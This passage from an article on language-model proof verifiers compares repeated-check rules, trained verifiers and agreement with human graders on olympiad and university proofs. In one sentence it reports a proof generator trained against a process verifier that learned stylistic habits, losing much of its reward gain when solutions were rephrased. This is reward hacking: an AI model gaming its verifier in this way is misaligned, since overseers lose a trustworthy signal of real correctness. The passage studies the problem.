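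The price is more false negatives. If one check accepts correct proofs at rate t and flawed ones at rate f, then n independent checks all accept them at rates tⁿ and fⁿ. On 1,000 proofs graded by people, a single check by GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and, as the team's other figures imply, about 34% of the flawed ones. The middle rows below show what would happen if repeated checks erred independently. The last row gives the measured result for the team's best method, with up to seven checks:

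| Checks | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 34% |
| 2, independent | 16% | 11% |
| 3, independent | 23% | 4% |
| 7, independent | 45% | 0.05% |
| Up to 7, measured | 15% | 18% |

The real checks rejected far fewer correct proofs than independent checks would have, but they also missed far more errors. The checks were not identical, because the method examines the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops at the first error. Still, a fall from 34% to only 18% suggests that all the checks miss many of the same flaws.

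The number of checks worth running depends on how a system uses the verdicts. In repeated sampling, another proof can replace a rejected one, and the ceiling on accuracy depends on t/f, which rises with every check if the checks are independent. In reinforcement learning, signal strength depends on t − f, which would rise from 0.58 with one check to 0.73 with three, then fall to 0.54 with seven. The measured method gave 0.67. A strict rule is therefore safer for choosing a proof to submit than for supplying a reward.

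Some of the apparent false negatives were correct rejections. The team reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders missed in nine, objected to something minor in nine, and made a nonsensical objection in two. For Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense. With a weak verifier, the rule mostly adds false alarms unless something like DeepSeek's second check removes them.

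The team also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its own solutions to the IMO 2025 problems until the verifier accepted them. By the team's own grading, the score rose from 13 of 42 points to 17 with 12 repeated checks of the whole proof, and to 22 with the method that divides the proof. These results are only suggestive because they come from six problems and one run per method. On one problem, the revisions lowered the score from 6 to 4.

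### Stricter verifiers and better ones

Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a rule that rejects a proof if any step is judged wrong. Precision rose, but the verifier rejected so many correct proofs that overall accuracy fell. This is likely with long proofs, because even a small chance of misjudging each correct step adds up. Huang, Tang and colleagues probably avoided much of this loss by checking each proof in a few large pieces.

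Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30B-parameter verifier on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. On proofs from 2025 competitions, its precision rose from 23% to 54%, while it still accepted 95% of the correct ones. But on an even mix of right and wrong solutions to 19 hard problems with known answers, its precision went from 60% to 63%, a change within the margin of error.

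Their figures imply that, before training, the verifier accepted 67% of solutions with right answers and 44% of those with wrong answers. After training, it accepted 17% and 10%, respectively. A good proof verifier should reject some solutions with right answers because their reasoning is flawed, but it should reject solutions with wrong answers far more often. Training mostly made this verifier stricter with both groups. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it learned to recognize poor style, such as missing justifications, more than bad mathematics.

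A proof's style can help predict whether it is correct. One rule, tested on another set of graded proofs, rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and otherwise accepts it only if the text contains a row of three hyphens. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote many of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. A generator can learn such habits too. *Checking the Checkers* describes one that was trained against a process verifier and lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions.

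DeepSeek's second check addresses part of this problem, because a criticism of style has to identify a real flaw. It doesn't help when the verifier finds no fault with a flawed proof written in good style.

### Comparisons with human graders in 2026

For the 2026 USAMO, MathArena had three models grade proofs and then had people review all the solutions. These are the scores for three of the generators:

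| Proofs written by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4's grades matched the human reviewers' almost exactly, although the humans reviewed the proofs after the models had graded them, so the models' grades may have influenced theirs. GPT-5.4 was also the best of the three at writing proofs. Nearly all of its proofs were correct, so a judge that gave them all full marks would have been off by only five points. This makes the weaker models look accurate when they judge GPT-5.4's proofs, but the other rows show that they grade leniently.

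*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results. People inserted errors into correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO, producing 48 solutions to be graded from 0 to 7. Agreement was measured with a statistic that is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large differences more. Two experts agreed at 0.76. No model exceeded 0.53 without a reference solution and grading scheme, and even with them, every model stayed below 0.70 under standard prompting. An error inserted into an otherwise polished proof may be harder to notice than one a model makes, and choosing the right partial credit is harder than accepting or rejecting a proof.

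Models are also lenient when they grade university mathematics. Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026), in *QEDBENCH*, compared seven models with 48 expert graders on proofs for 272 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored proofs up to 0.18 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested models on judging proofs as correct or incorrect, without partial credit, and found balanced accuracies from 76.6% for the open model Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger ones but accepted flawed proofs 13 percentage points more often. They sometimes repeated the flawed argument and approved it, or filled a gap themselves without counting it as an error. Checking each proof twelve times, using eight different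 prompts, and accepting it only if at least eight of the twelve checks did raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 75.5% to 85.2% on one of the three test sets. This threshold is stricter than a majority but avoids rejecting a proof over one complaint. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports a similar 82.4% for a 32B verifier trained for the task and tested on a different set of human-graded proofs.

A reference solution can make up for a weaker judge. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), inexpensive models given one were as accurate as frontier models at passing or failing proofs. But a reference does not always help. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs by a considerably weaker model, GPT-OSS, for the two hardest USAMO 2025 problems they tried. All 48 had critical errors, and GPT-5 accepted seven, so its accuracy was about 85% even though every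 proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote of five judgments fixed this.
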